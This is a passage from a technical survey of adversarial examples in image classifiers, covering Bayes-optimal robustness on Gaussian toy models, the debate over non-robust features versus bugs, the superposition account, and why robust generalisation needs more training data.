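A similar result holds for the factor analysers. As σ shrinks, the density of an image depends almost entirely on its squared distance from the nearest sheet, divided by 2σ². If σ is the same in both classes, the optimal classifier picks the class with the nearer sheet. A perturbation of length t changes the distance to any sheet by at most t, so it cannot change the classifier's choice if t is less than half the smallest gap between sheets of different classes. The proof also assumes that the sheets within each class are well separated. On the symmetric male/female dataset, the average distance from an image to the nearest sheet of the other class was 6.2, and attacks on the optimal classifier needed an average l2 perturbation of 3.3, close to half that distance.

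The classifier remains robust when the noise is mildly unequal. If both noise levels are small but one class has twice the σ of the other, then by the same argument the boundary lies one third of the way across the gap from the narrower class. With a ratio of ten, it lies one eleventh of the way across.

Even when both classes have the same variances, the optimal classifier is fragile if the gap it relies on is small. Suppose the class means are at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and both classes have standard deviation 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. For two Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix Σ and means μ and −μ, the optimal classifier is linear with weights Σ⁻¹μ, as *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) sets out. Here the weights are (1, 1000). The classifier relies almost entirely on the second coordinate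 and makes practically no errors, but its boundary is only 0.10 from each mean. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.2 can change its prediction on nearly every point.

*SynBench* (2022) gives the classifier with the highest robust accuracy for the same kind of data. Its weights are Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the shift within the budget that minimises (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z). For a budget of 0.2, the boundary moves to 0.92 from each mean, and the error rate is about 15% on unaltered points and 20% under attack. For round Gaussians with equally common classes, z points in the same direction as μ, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) shows that the conflict between accuracy and robustness also fades for certain Gaussian mixtures on a low-dimensional surface. As the input dimension grows relative to the dimension of the surface, the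 Bayes-optimal classifier's error rate under attack approaches the lowest possible.

### A narrow class and a wide class

A more severe kind of fragility arises when one class is far narrower than the other in some direction. Take a single coordinate t with mean zero in both classes and standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The two densities are equal when

t² = 2 ln(1/0.01) / (1/0.01² − 1/1²) = 9.21/9,999,

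which gives t = ±0.030. The optimal classifier answers "narrow" between these two points and "wide" outside them. It makes errors on about 1.3% of inputs, yet a perturbation of just over 0.03 changes its answer on any narrow point that it gets right. The wide class is much safer, since its median point is 0.64 from the boundary. Moving the boundary out to ±0.5 would protect the narrow class but raise the error rate to 19%.

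Evidence for the narrow class from other coordinates moves the boundary surprisingly little. Such evidence is measured in nats, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. Fifty nats of evidence favours the narrow class by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, but it adds only 50 to the logarithm in the formula. Then t² becomes 2 × (4.61 + 50)/9,999, and the boundary moves only to ±0.105. The penalty for leaving the narrow range grows with the square of t/0.01, so it soon outweighs almost any fixed amount of evidence.

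Even when the optimal classifier is fragile, a robust classifier can be nearly as accurate. Suppose the 50 nats come from a second coordinate with standard deviation 0.1 in both classes and means of 0.5 and −0.5. A classifier that uses only the sign of this coordinate makes about three errors in ten million, and its boundary is 0.5 from a typical point. The Bayes-optimal classifier makes slightly fewer errors by also using t, but this brings its boundary to within about 0.10 of a typical narrow point.

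Richardson and Weiss prove the general result for Gaussian classes. If the standard deviation of one class in its narrowest direction shrinks to zero while the other class keeps some spread in every direction, almost every point of the narrow class ends up arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary. This holds in any fixed dimension, but for a given standard deviation, the distance to the boundary also depends on the dimension. If 10,000 independent coordinates all have standard deviation 0.01 in one class and 1 in the other, each adds evidence for the narrow class, and the boundary is about 2.0 from a typical narrow point instead of 0.03.

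The optimal classifier can also be fragile when the data isn't Gaussian. Richardson and Weiss consider features that take a limited number of values. If one feature almost always has the same value in class 1, while every combination of values has some probability in class 2, changing that feature by one step can change the optimal classifier's answer.

In the asymmetric image datasets, each class has a broad component that serves as the wide class for the other class's narrow sheets. The average perturbation needed to fool the optimal classifier fell from 3.3 to 0.9 for male/female, from 3.1 to 0.8 for smiling and from 3.0 to 0.5 for the digits 0 and 6. For faces, the researchers found that perturbations averaging less than 1.5 were almost invisible, while those around 3 visibly changed the picture.

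### What learners find on the symmetric datasets

On the symmetric datasets an accurate and robust classifier exists, so any fragility in a trained classifier must come from the learning method or the limited training data. On all 15 datasets, Richardson and Weiss trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They also trained support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary with the largest margin between the classes. A linear SVM has a flat boundary. An SVM with a radial kernel scores an input by its similarity to training images, which is exp(−γr²) for two images a distance r apart. A larger γ makes the kernel narrower, so only very close images count as similar.

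The table gives the average l2 size of successful attacks on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Bayes-optimal | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | Radial SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

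The network classified at least 98% of unaltered test images correctly on every dataset, but it was always easier to fool than the optimal classifier. For faces, attacks on the network needed only about a quarter of the distance required to fool the optimal classifier, compared with 62% and 70% for digits. The linear SVM was also accurate but even easier to fool, because its flat boundary cannot match the curved optimal one.

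Richardson and Weiss then trained the network on up to a million images, with up to 32 filters in the first layer and up to 20 layers. None of these changes noticeably improved its robustness. They also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a parameter that trades accuracy for robustness. Only one of the values they tried produced a robust network, and that network was considerably less accurate than the radial SVM. Why ordinary training misses the robust boundary is a separate question about implicit bias.

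### Is the fragility avoidable?

Richardson and Weiss conclude that adversarial examples are often an avoidable "bug" of current training methods. Their optimal classifier proves that a robust solution exists on their symmetric data, but they built it from the true densities, which a learner doesn't have. A robust solution can exist without being learnable from a practical amount of data. For example, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) presents a problem on which any robust learner that beats chance needs an amount of data exponential in the dimension. The case for avoidability therefore depends heavily on the radial SVM, which was trained on the same finite samples as the network.

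That evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The radial SVM's accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 86% to 100%, so on some datasets it was less accurate than the network. Its robustness also depended on γ. Richardson and Weiss chose the highest value that still gave high accuracy, and report that an overly wide kernel behaves much like the fragile linear SVM.

A narrow kernel can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained two radial SVMs on a two-feature toy dataset, one with a wide kernel (γ = 100) and one with a narrow kernel (γ = 10,000). Both classified every test point correctly. Attacks on the wide-kernel SVM followed the gradient to the boundary. From the same starting points, attacks on the narrow-kernel SVM moved away from the boundary or took far more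 steps to reach it, because the gradient of the score was nearly zero between the training points.

Something similar may have happened with the face and digit images. On the five datasets where the radial SVM classified every unaltered image correctly, the attack still failed on between 4% and 22% of images, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. It never failed against the optimal classifier. The averages in the table exclude failed attacks, and some of the successful ones may have changed the image more than necessary. Richardson and Weiss repeated some experiments with a stronger attack and got similar results, but that attack also follows gradients. The distances for the radial SVM are best read as upper estimates.

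Later work on kernels is divided. *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* (Wang, 2021) found that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that on several sets of small images, kernel machines usually lost accuracy more slowly than normally trained networks as the budget grew. It also found that narrower kernels were more robust. To check whether flat gradients explained the result, the paper used an attack that estimates the slope from the classifier's outputs, and found no sign of the problem in standard kernel machines. But such an attack can also stall where the outputs barely change.

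Accuracy under attack depended heavily on the choice of kernel machine. On handwritten Japanese characters with an l-infinity budget of 40/255, a radial-kernel machine trained with the logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 16.2% for a radial SVM and 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. Yadav and colleagues tuned the kernel width separately for each machine, so the training loss alone may not explain the difference between the two kernel machines. On CIFAR-10, kernel machines had only a small advantage over fully connected networks, at most four percentage points on four of five class pairs. A small convolutional network matched the kernel machines under l2 attacks and did better under l-infinity attacks.

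Richardson and Weiss tested only variants of one simple convolutional design from a standard software library, so their network results do not show how later architectures or training methods would do on the same data. Yadav and colleagues provide some indirect support on real images, where a much larger convolutional network was more accurate than a small one but lost accuracy faster under attack.

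The face images are somewhat blurred samples from a fitted model. Networks trained on them were only about five percentage points less accurate on real photographs than networks trained on photographs, so the samples preserve much of what distinguishes the classes. But the researchers set the equal noise level of 0.01 by hand, and ordinary accuracy cannot show whether real classes have equal variances. When they trained on real CelebA and CIFAR-10 images, the radial SVM again took larger perturbations to fool than the network did, but on the CIFAR-10 pairs it was also about 7% less accurate on average. The optimal classifier for these photographs is unknown, so this result cannot show whether a learner could have had both the network's accuracy and the SVM's robustness.

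## Features that predict the label but are easily reversed

In the Gaussian examples, a narrow coordinate can predict the label very well even though a small perturbation reverses it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain many such patterns. On this account, a network is fragile because it has correctly learned predictive patterns that people do not notice. Rival accounts attribute the fragility to faults in the trained network or to the way networks store information, and each has toy distributions that support it.

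### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its values have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. E stands for the average over the data.

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ. Its value then tends to have the same sign as the label.
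- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where the minimum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. The correlation with the label survives the worst perturbation of every input.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ well above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative.

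A classifier in this framework outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the features. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for its usefulness, so the classifier relies on non-robust features whenever they help. Adversarial training penalises features that an attacker can reverse.

### One strong coordinate and many weak ones

These definitions grew out of a toy distribution by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 coordinates:

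x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

x₂, …, x_(d+1) are independent normal numbers with mean ηy and variance 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak coordinates has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%.

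An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift every weak coordinate by that amount towards the wrong label. Their average then has mean −0.03y, and the accuracy of its sign falls to Φ(−3), or 0.13%. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong coordinate, which starts at +1 or −1, so that sign is still correct 95% of the time.

Under these definitions, the scaled average of the weak coordinates has a usefulness of 0.95, which the attack changes to −0.95. The strong coordinate has a usefulness of 0.90, which the attack reduces to 0.84. The average is more useful when there is no attack, which is a reason to expect ordinary training to favour it.

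Which feature is robust depends on the norm. Reversing the sign of the strong coordinate takes a perturbation with an l2 length just over 1. Moving the weak average from 0.03 to zero requires changing 10,000 coordinates by 0.03 each, a perturbation with an l2 length of 3. With an l2 budget of 2, an attacker can always reverse the strong coordinate, but the weak average still predicts the label correctly 84% of the time.

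### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier on this distribution can be both very accurate and robust. If its error rate on unaltered inputs is e, its robust accuracy against an l-infinity budget of 2η or more is at most

e · p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%.

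In the proof, the attacker shifts each weak coordinate by 2η, which gives these coordinates exactly the distribution they have in the other class. Attacked inputs from class +1 with a correct strong coordinate then have the same distribution as unaltered inputs from class −1 with an incorrect one. Outputting +1 is right for the attacked inputs and wrong for the unaltered ones. The attacked inputs make up a share p of class +1 and the unaltered ones a share 1 − p of class −1, so each percentage point of ordinary error allows at most p/(1 − p) points of robust accuracy.

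More data cannot remove this conflict, because the theorem also covers the Bayes-optimal classifier. With the values above, that classifier combines the strong coordinate with the weak ones and is 99.95% accurate, but the attack reduces its accuracy to about 0.6%. For η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975, Tsipras and colleagues show that a linear SVM trained on unlimited data is over 99% accurate without the attack but under 1% accurate with it. Adversarial training produces a classifier with accuracy p both with and without the attack.

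The theorem requires p < 1, because if the strong coordinate were always correct, a classifier could use it alone without losing accuracy. It also requires a perturbation budget large enough to make the weak coordinates resemble those of the other class. At that budget, the most probable label of the attacked input is usually the attacker's target, so even an ideal observer would normally choose it. This counts as an error under the corrupted-instance definition, which the theorem uses. Truth proximity, the assumption that small perturbations leave the correct label unchanged, does not hold here in any useful sense.

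Yang and colleagues object that the conflict disappears when the classes are well separated. If any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class with the nearest possible input stays correct under every perturbation shorter than r, for the same reason as the nearest-sheet classifier on the symmetric face images. This argument does not apply to the toy distribution, whose classes overlap because a normally distributed coordinate can take any value in either class.

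Yang and colleagues found that images with different labels in standard datasets are separated by several times the usual budget, and concluded that the trade-off is not inherent. But distances between sampled points cannot establish this on their own. Among 50,000 points drawn from the distribution above, the closest pair with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart in the l-infinity norm, because two points almost always differ greatly in at least one of 10,000 noisy coordinates. The sample would look separated by about 70 times the budget of 0.06, yet the theorem would still apply. A classifier could be robust on those 50,000 points, but it would fail on new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all possible inputs, while their measurements concern only the images in a dataset.

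Evidence from training is also mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when training examples were few, especially on MNIST, but lowered it on full datasets. The drop may occur because a robust classifier has to give up useful weak features, as it does in the toy distribution. It may also reflect poor generalisation, since Yang and colleagues' robustly trained networks did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap on two datasets and improved test accuracy with and without attacks. At least part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the training methods.

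### Two Gaussians and a mismatch between distances

Ilyas and colleagues also present a toy distribution in which the fragility comes from how much the data vary in each direction. The classes are again two Gaussians with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. A learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable, and uses them to build a linear classifier with weights Σ⁻¹μ.

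This classifier measures a change δ by its Mahalanobis length, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which counts standard deviations of the data in each direction. The attacker's budget uses the l2 norm, which treats all directions alike. If one coordinate has standard deviation 1 and another 0.01, a change of 0.1 has the same l2 length in either, but it is 0.1 standard deviations in the first and 10 in the second. If the second coordinate predicts the label, it is therefore a non-robust feature.

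A theorem turns this mismatch into a number. It lets the attacker raise the loss while paying a penalty, with a price C, for longer perturbations. If σᵢ is the variance along axis i, the attack raises the loss, up to a constant factor, by

Σᵢ (Cσᵢ/(Cσᵢ − 1))² − d.

For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when all the variances are equal. In two dimensions with C = 20, variances of 1 and 1 give 0.22, while variances of 1.9 and 0.1 give 3.05. The formula measures how improbable an attacker can make a point under its own class. Because it does not contain μ, it does not directly measure how often the predicted label changes.

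Adversarial training in this model keeps the true mean but replaces each variance σ with

σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4),

where λ falls as the budget grows. The effect is to inflate the small variances most, so the classifier stops trusting the narrow directions. In the earlier example with means ±(1, 0.1) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, ordinary training gives weights of (1, 1000). With λ = 10, the formula gives weights of about (0.84, 0.97). The boundary moves from 0.10 to 0.73 from each mean, but the error rate rises from practically zero to about 13%.

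The angle between the weights and the line joining the class means also falls from 84° to 43°. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this closer alignment is why the gradients of adversarially trained image networks look more meaningful to people.

Non-robust features do not always force a choice between accuracy and robustness. In one two-dimensional example, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but the classifier that ordinary training finds is fragile because it also uses a predictive coordinate that the robust one ignores.

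### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether photographs contain useful, non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that seem to be mislabelled. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class and used PGD, with an l2 budget of 0.5, to alter the image so that the network's prediction moved towards that class. They then gave the altered image the target label, so a picture of a dog might look unchanged but be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

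| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts photographs into nine broad classes, and its perturbation budget was 3. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either dataset, so the networks had learned something that applies to ordinary images.

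The relabelling in the last row is the harder test. Every dog now has the label of the next class, so a network that relied on visible shapes would mislabel ordinary dogs. The trained network was right on 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and gave the shifted label on only 16.2%. When the perturbations were made with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network was right on only 5.8% and gave the shifted label on 65.5%. Small perturbations made with that adversarially trained network apparently carried little information about the target class.

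A companion experiment removed the easily reversed features instead. Each new training image began as an unrelated image, whose pixels were adjusted until an adversarially trained network's internal activity matched its activity on a real training image. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on the normal test set and 48.2% under attacks with an l2 budget of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. The training method was the same, so the change in the data must have caused the gain in robustness.

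Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the perturbations also carry faint robust cues, which account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. This objection is weaker for the version with shifted labels, because the robust cues there mostly point to the wrong class. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, treats the experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. He trained a network on unmodified images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set.

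A linear example shows how the second classifier can learn from the first. If the first classifier outputs the sign of wᵀx, an l2 attack pushes an input towards a random target t = ±1 by adding εt·w/‖w‖. When the product of the new label t and the altered input is averaged over many examples, the original images cancel out because t is random, leaving ε·w/‖w‖. A second classifier that uses this average recovers the direction of w exactly. The perturbations thus transmit the first classifier's rule, and the second classifier does well on ordinary data if that rule was accurate.

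Theoretical work has extended this idea to networks. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* analyses a network with one hidden layer and mutually orthogonal training points. It shows that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class information for generalisation, and that under mild conditions the decision boundary learned from perturbations matches the one learned from ordinary data, except in certain regions. In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki drop the restriction on the data and show that a wide network trained on perturbed, mislabelled inputs makes the same predictions as one trained on clean, correctly labelled inputs. Their proof assumes two classes, random target labels, a fixed output layer and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. These theorems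 explain why the experiment works, but they do not establish whether the rule transmitted through the perturbations comes from the data or from a peculiarity of the network.

### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that carry almost no features of the target class. He suspected that PGD perturbations pick up such features because PGD follows the gradient towards that class. For example, if pictures of planes often have blue backgrounds, perturbing a picture of a dog so that a classifier labels it "plane" may make the image slightly bluer.

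Nakkiran's attack is designed to find a perturbation that fools the target network but leaves ten other networks correct. It lowers the sum of the target network's loss on the wrong label and the other ten networks' average loss on the correct label. All of the networks were ResNet18s, a standard 18-layer convolutional design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The figures below are for an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

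| Measure | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After retraining: accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After retraining: accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack fools its target almost as often as PGD, but its perturbations do not transfer to another network or help one learn the correct classes. A network retrained on the perturbed inputs learned to label each class as the next one. Ordinary networks therefore misclassify some points near their inputs for reasons that do not correspond to useful patterns in the data.

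Nakkiran also constructed a toy distribution, called "adversarial squares", that can be classified robustly. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1. Every pixel has random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can distinguish black from white under any l-infinity perturbation of up to 0.9. But when he trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to use the pixel noise to tell very similar images apart, and its output has to change sharply between them.

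The definition of a non-robust feature is also a problem. Nakkiran points out that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on the data and differs only at nearby points that never occur. Every distribution with a robust feature therefore has non-robust features as well, so we learn nothing about the data from the fact that they exist. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows some artificial combinations of features, and rely on the retraining experiments for their stronger claim.

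Ilyas et al. reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that such features exist and would leave networks fragile even if every bug were fixed. They also see the failure of Nakkiran's perturbations to transfer between networks as support for their view. In their own experiments, the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled images were also the ones that attacks on the original network fooled most often. Nakkiran's perturbations fit that trend, since they don't transfer and networks don't learn anything useful from them.

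### Networks that store more features than they have dimensions

A more recent account attributes fragility to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Here "feature" has a different meaning: a direction in the network's internal activity that represents some property of the input. A layer with m units has room for only m directions at right angles, so a network that stores more must let some of them overlap. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength, the network reads feature j as

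aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their interference adds up.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. If all 100 directions have length 1 and are spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, the dot product of two directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.2. If we ignore the final ReLU, an l2 perturbation can then change the reading of one feature √(100/20) ≈ 2.2 times as much as it could without overlap. For an l-infinity perturbation, which can change all 100 inputs at once, the factor is about 17. Many tiny changes add up to a large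 one, as they do with the weak coordinates of Tsipras and colleagues.

Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition through sparsity, the probability that an input feature is zero. Sparse features rarely interfere, so the network can store more of them. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were more vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as a typical input, except for a temporary drop in vulnerability when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per hidden unit and roughly halved the average interference in the networks compared.

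These experiments have no classes, so none of the three definitions of an adversarial example applies. An attack instead succeeds by increasing the reconstruction error. Changing the sparsity also changes the data, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than created it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a labelled task. The input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network has to pass this information through m hidden units. The researchers can recompute the correct label after any perturbation, and they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct label.

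When the network had as many hidden units as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With the number of hidden units fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew. When the researchers forced one class's direction to be at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. They also report that PGD perturbations closely matched the best possible attack computed from the network's weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence for superposition, because a gradient attack on any linear network should find nearly the same direction.

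Results on the same task suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

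### What would tell the accounts apart

No single explanation of adversarial examples fits all the toy experiments. The average of the weak coordinates is a single linear output with no superposition and no training errors, yet an attack reduces its accuracy to 0.13%. In the squares and in the task with k classes, an accurate and robust rule exists, so the vulnerability must come from the trained network.

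| Toy distribution | What the researchers vary | Where the fragility comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak coordinates | Ordinary or adversarial training | Useful evidence that an attacker can reverse |
| Two Gaussians | Covariance and budget | Unequal spread of the data |
| Black and white squares | Length of training | Fitting wrong labels |
| 100 features in 20 units | Sparsity; adversarial training | Overlapping features |
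| Largest of k totals | Hidden units; correlations between inputs | Overlapping features |

On photographs, several standard observations have more than one possible explanation. Attacks may transfer because networks learn the same non-robust patterns, or because correlations in the data lead them to arrange overlapping features in the same way. In Gorton and Lewis's alternative explanation of the wrong-label experiment, the perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features. Images rebuilt from a robust network are ambiguous evidence too, because removing features from the data also leaves a network with fewer to store.

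A more decisive test would change the network's capacity while keeping the data fixed. If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a network with enough capacity for all its features should become robust without adversarial training. If the cause is useful but reversible patterns in the data, extra capacity should make little difference. Removing label noise and training on far more images would test for the kind of bug in Nakkiran's squares.

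Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the output of image networks. On CIFAR-10, they measured how strongly each attack pushed towards the classes other than its source and target, and compared this with the pattern predicted by interference between classes in the output layer. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrowed layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 in a network without a narrow layer, apparently by confining the network's activity to fewer dimensions. Interference therefore explains much of an attack's structure only when the network represents the classes in few dimensions.

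Earlier layers might still contain overlapping features that this comparison misses. Gorton and Lewis looked for them in ResNet18s trained on ImageNet with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones, and in the last stage, PGD-attacked images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images. But a network that had discarded non-robust patterns would probably also be easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in these networks, so they could not measure how much of the fragility it causes.

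## Why robust generalisation can need more training examples

A training set can be large enough to train an accurate classifier but too small to train a robust one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a toy distribution made of two Gaussians. A classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for this distribution, and a very simple learner finds it if it has enough examples. Classifiers are fragile here because they have too little data, whereas in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with its strong and weak coordinates, accuracy and robustness conflict however much data there is.

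### The Gaussian model

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + noise.

Here θ is a fixed list of d numbers that the learner does not know. Its l2 length is √d, so a typical entry has size 1. Each coordinate has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker has an l-infinity budget of ε. The robust error is one minus the robust accuracy.

The learner multiplies each of its n training inputs by that input's label and averages the results. The average w equals θ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate. The learner classifies a new input x by the sign of wᵀx.

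Dividing the score by the length of w makes the errors easy to calculate. That length is about √d · √(1 + σ²/n), so the score of a new point from class +1 has a mean of about √d/√(1 + σ²/n) and a standard deviation of σ. The ordinary error is therefore

Φ( −(√d/σ) · 1/√(1 + σ²/n) ).

The best attack moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, divided by the length of w. When noise dominates w, that ratio is about 0.8√d, and the robust error is

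Φ( −(√d/σ) · [1/√(1 + σ²/n) − 0.8ε] ).

Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. The adversary can then change each coordinate by at most a quarter of the signal's size, which is a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation.

| Training examples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0044% | 53% |
| 2 | below 0.00001% | 7% |
| 3 | below 0.00001% | 0.5% |
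| 4 | below 0.00001% | 0.03% |

Training on a single example gives a classifier that is nearly perfect on ordinary inputs but does slightly worse than guessing under attack. Most of its weights are noise. Their effects largely cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

### Where the square root of d comes from

The robust error falls below one half when 1/√(1 + σ²/n) exceeds 0.8ε. For small ε, this requires n to be at least about 0.64ε²σ², which depends on the dimension d only through the noise σ. Schmidt and colleagues increase the noise with the dimension so that one example remains just enough for ordinary accuracy. The ordinary error from one example depends on roughly √d/σ², so keeping it constant requires σ² to grow like √d. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows like ε²√d.

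At d = 1,000,000, for instance, the matching noise level is 15.8. One training example still gives an ordinary error of about 0.003%, but the robust error is almost 100%, and getting it below 50% takes 11 examples. If the noise had stayed at 5, two examples would have been more than enough.

The first half of the theorem concerns the averaging classifier. If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, then 64ε²√d examples give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. For smaller ε, one example is enough. The second half covers every learning algorithm. If σ is proportional to d^(1/4), the entries of θ are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the number of training examples n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, then the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d). A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of one half, so in this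 range training data are practically no help against the attacker.

The proof of the second half depends on what a learner can know about θ. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is w multiplied by n/(n + σ²). Given the training data, a new point of class +1 is normally distributed around this estimate, and a new point of class −1 around its negative. If no entry of the estimate is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every point of class +1 and add it to every point of class −1. Given only the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution, although someone who knew θ could still distinguish them. The attack uses the same perturbation for every point in a class, whatever the learning algorithm, so it also transfers between classifiers.

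The theorem's constants are too loose to give useful bounds for the worked example. At d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, the first half requires 400 examples and a noise level of at most 0.31. With σ = 5, the second half rules out only training sets with fewer than about 0.02 examples. The table therefore describes only one learner, while the theorem shows that no learner can avoid the growth in the number of examples needed in higher dimensions.

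### Binary data and a thresholding step

Schmidt and colleagues also give a distribution on which the gap disappears if the learner can use a non-linear rule. In their Bernoulli model, every entry of θ and x is +1 or −1, and each xᵢ equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough to reach an ordinary error of 1%.

Linear classifiers again need more examples to generalise robustly, with the number at least of order ε²d/log d. No linear classifier achieves a small robust error when ε is above 3τ. Linear classifiers can be robust to perturbations of order d^(−1/4), and at that size they again need roughly √d examples.

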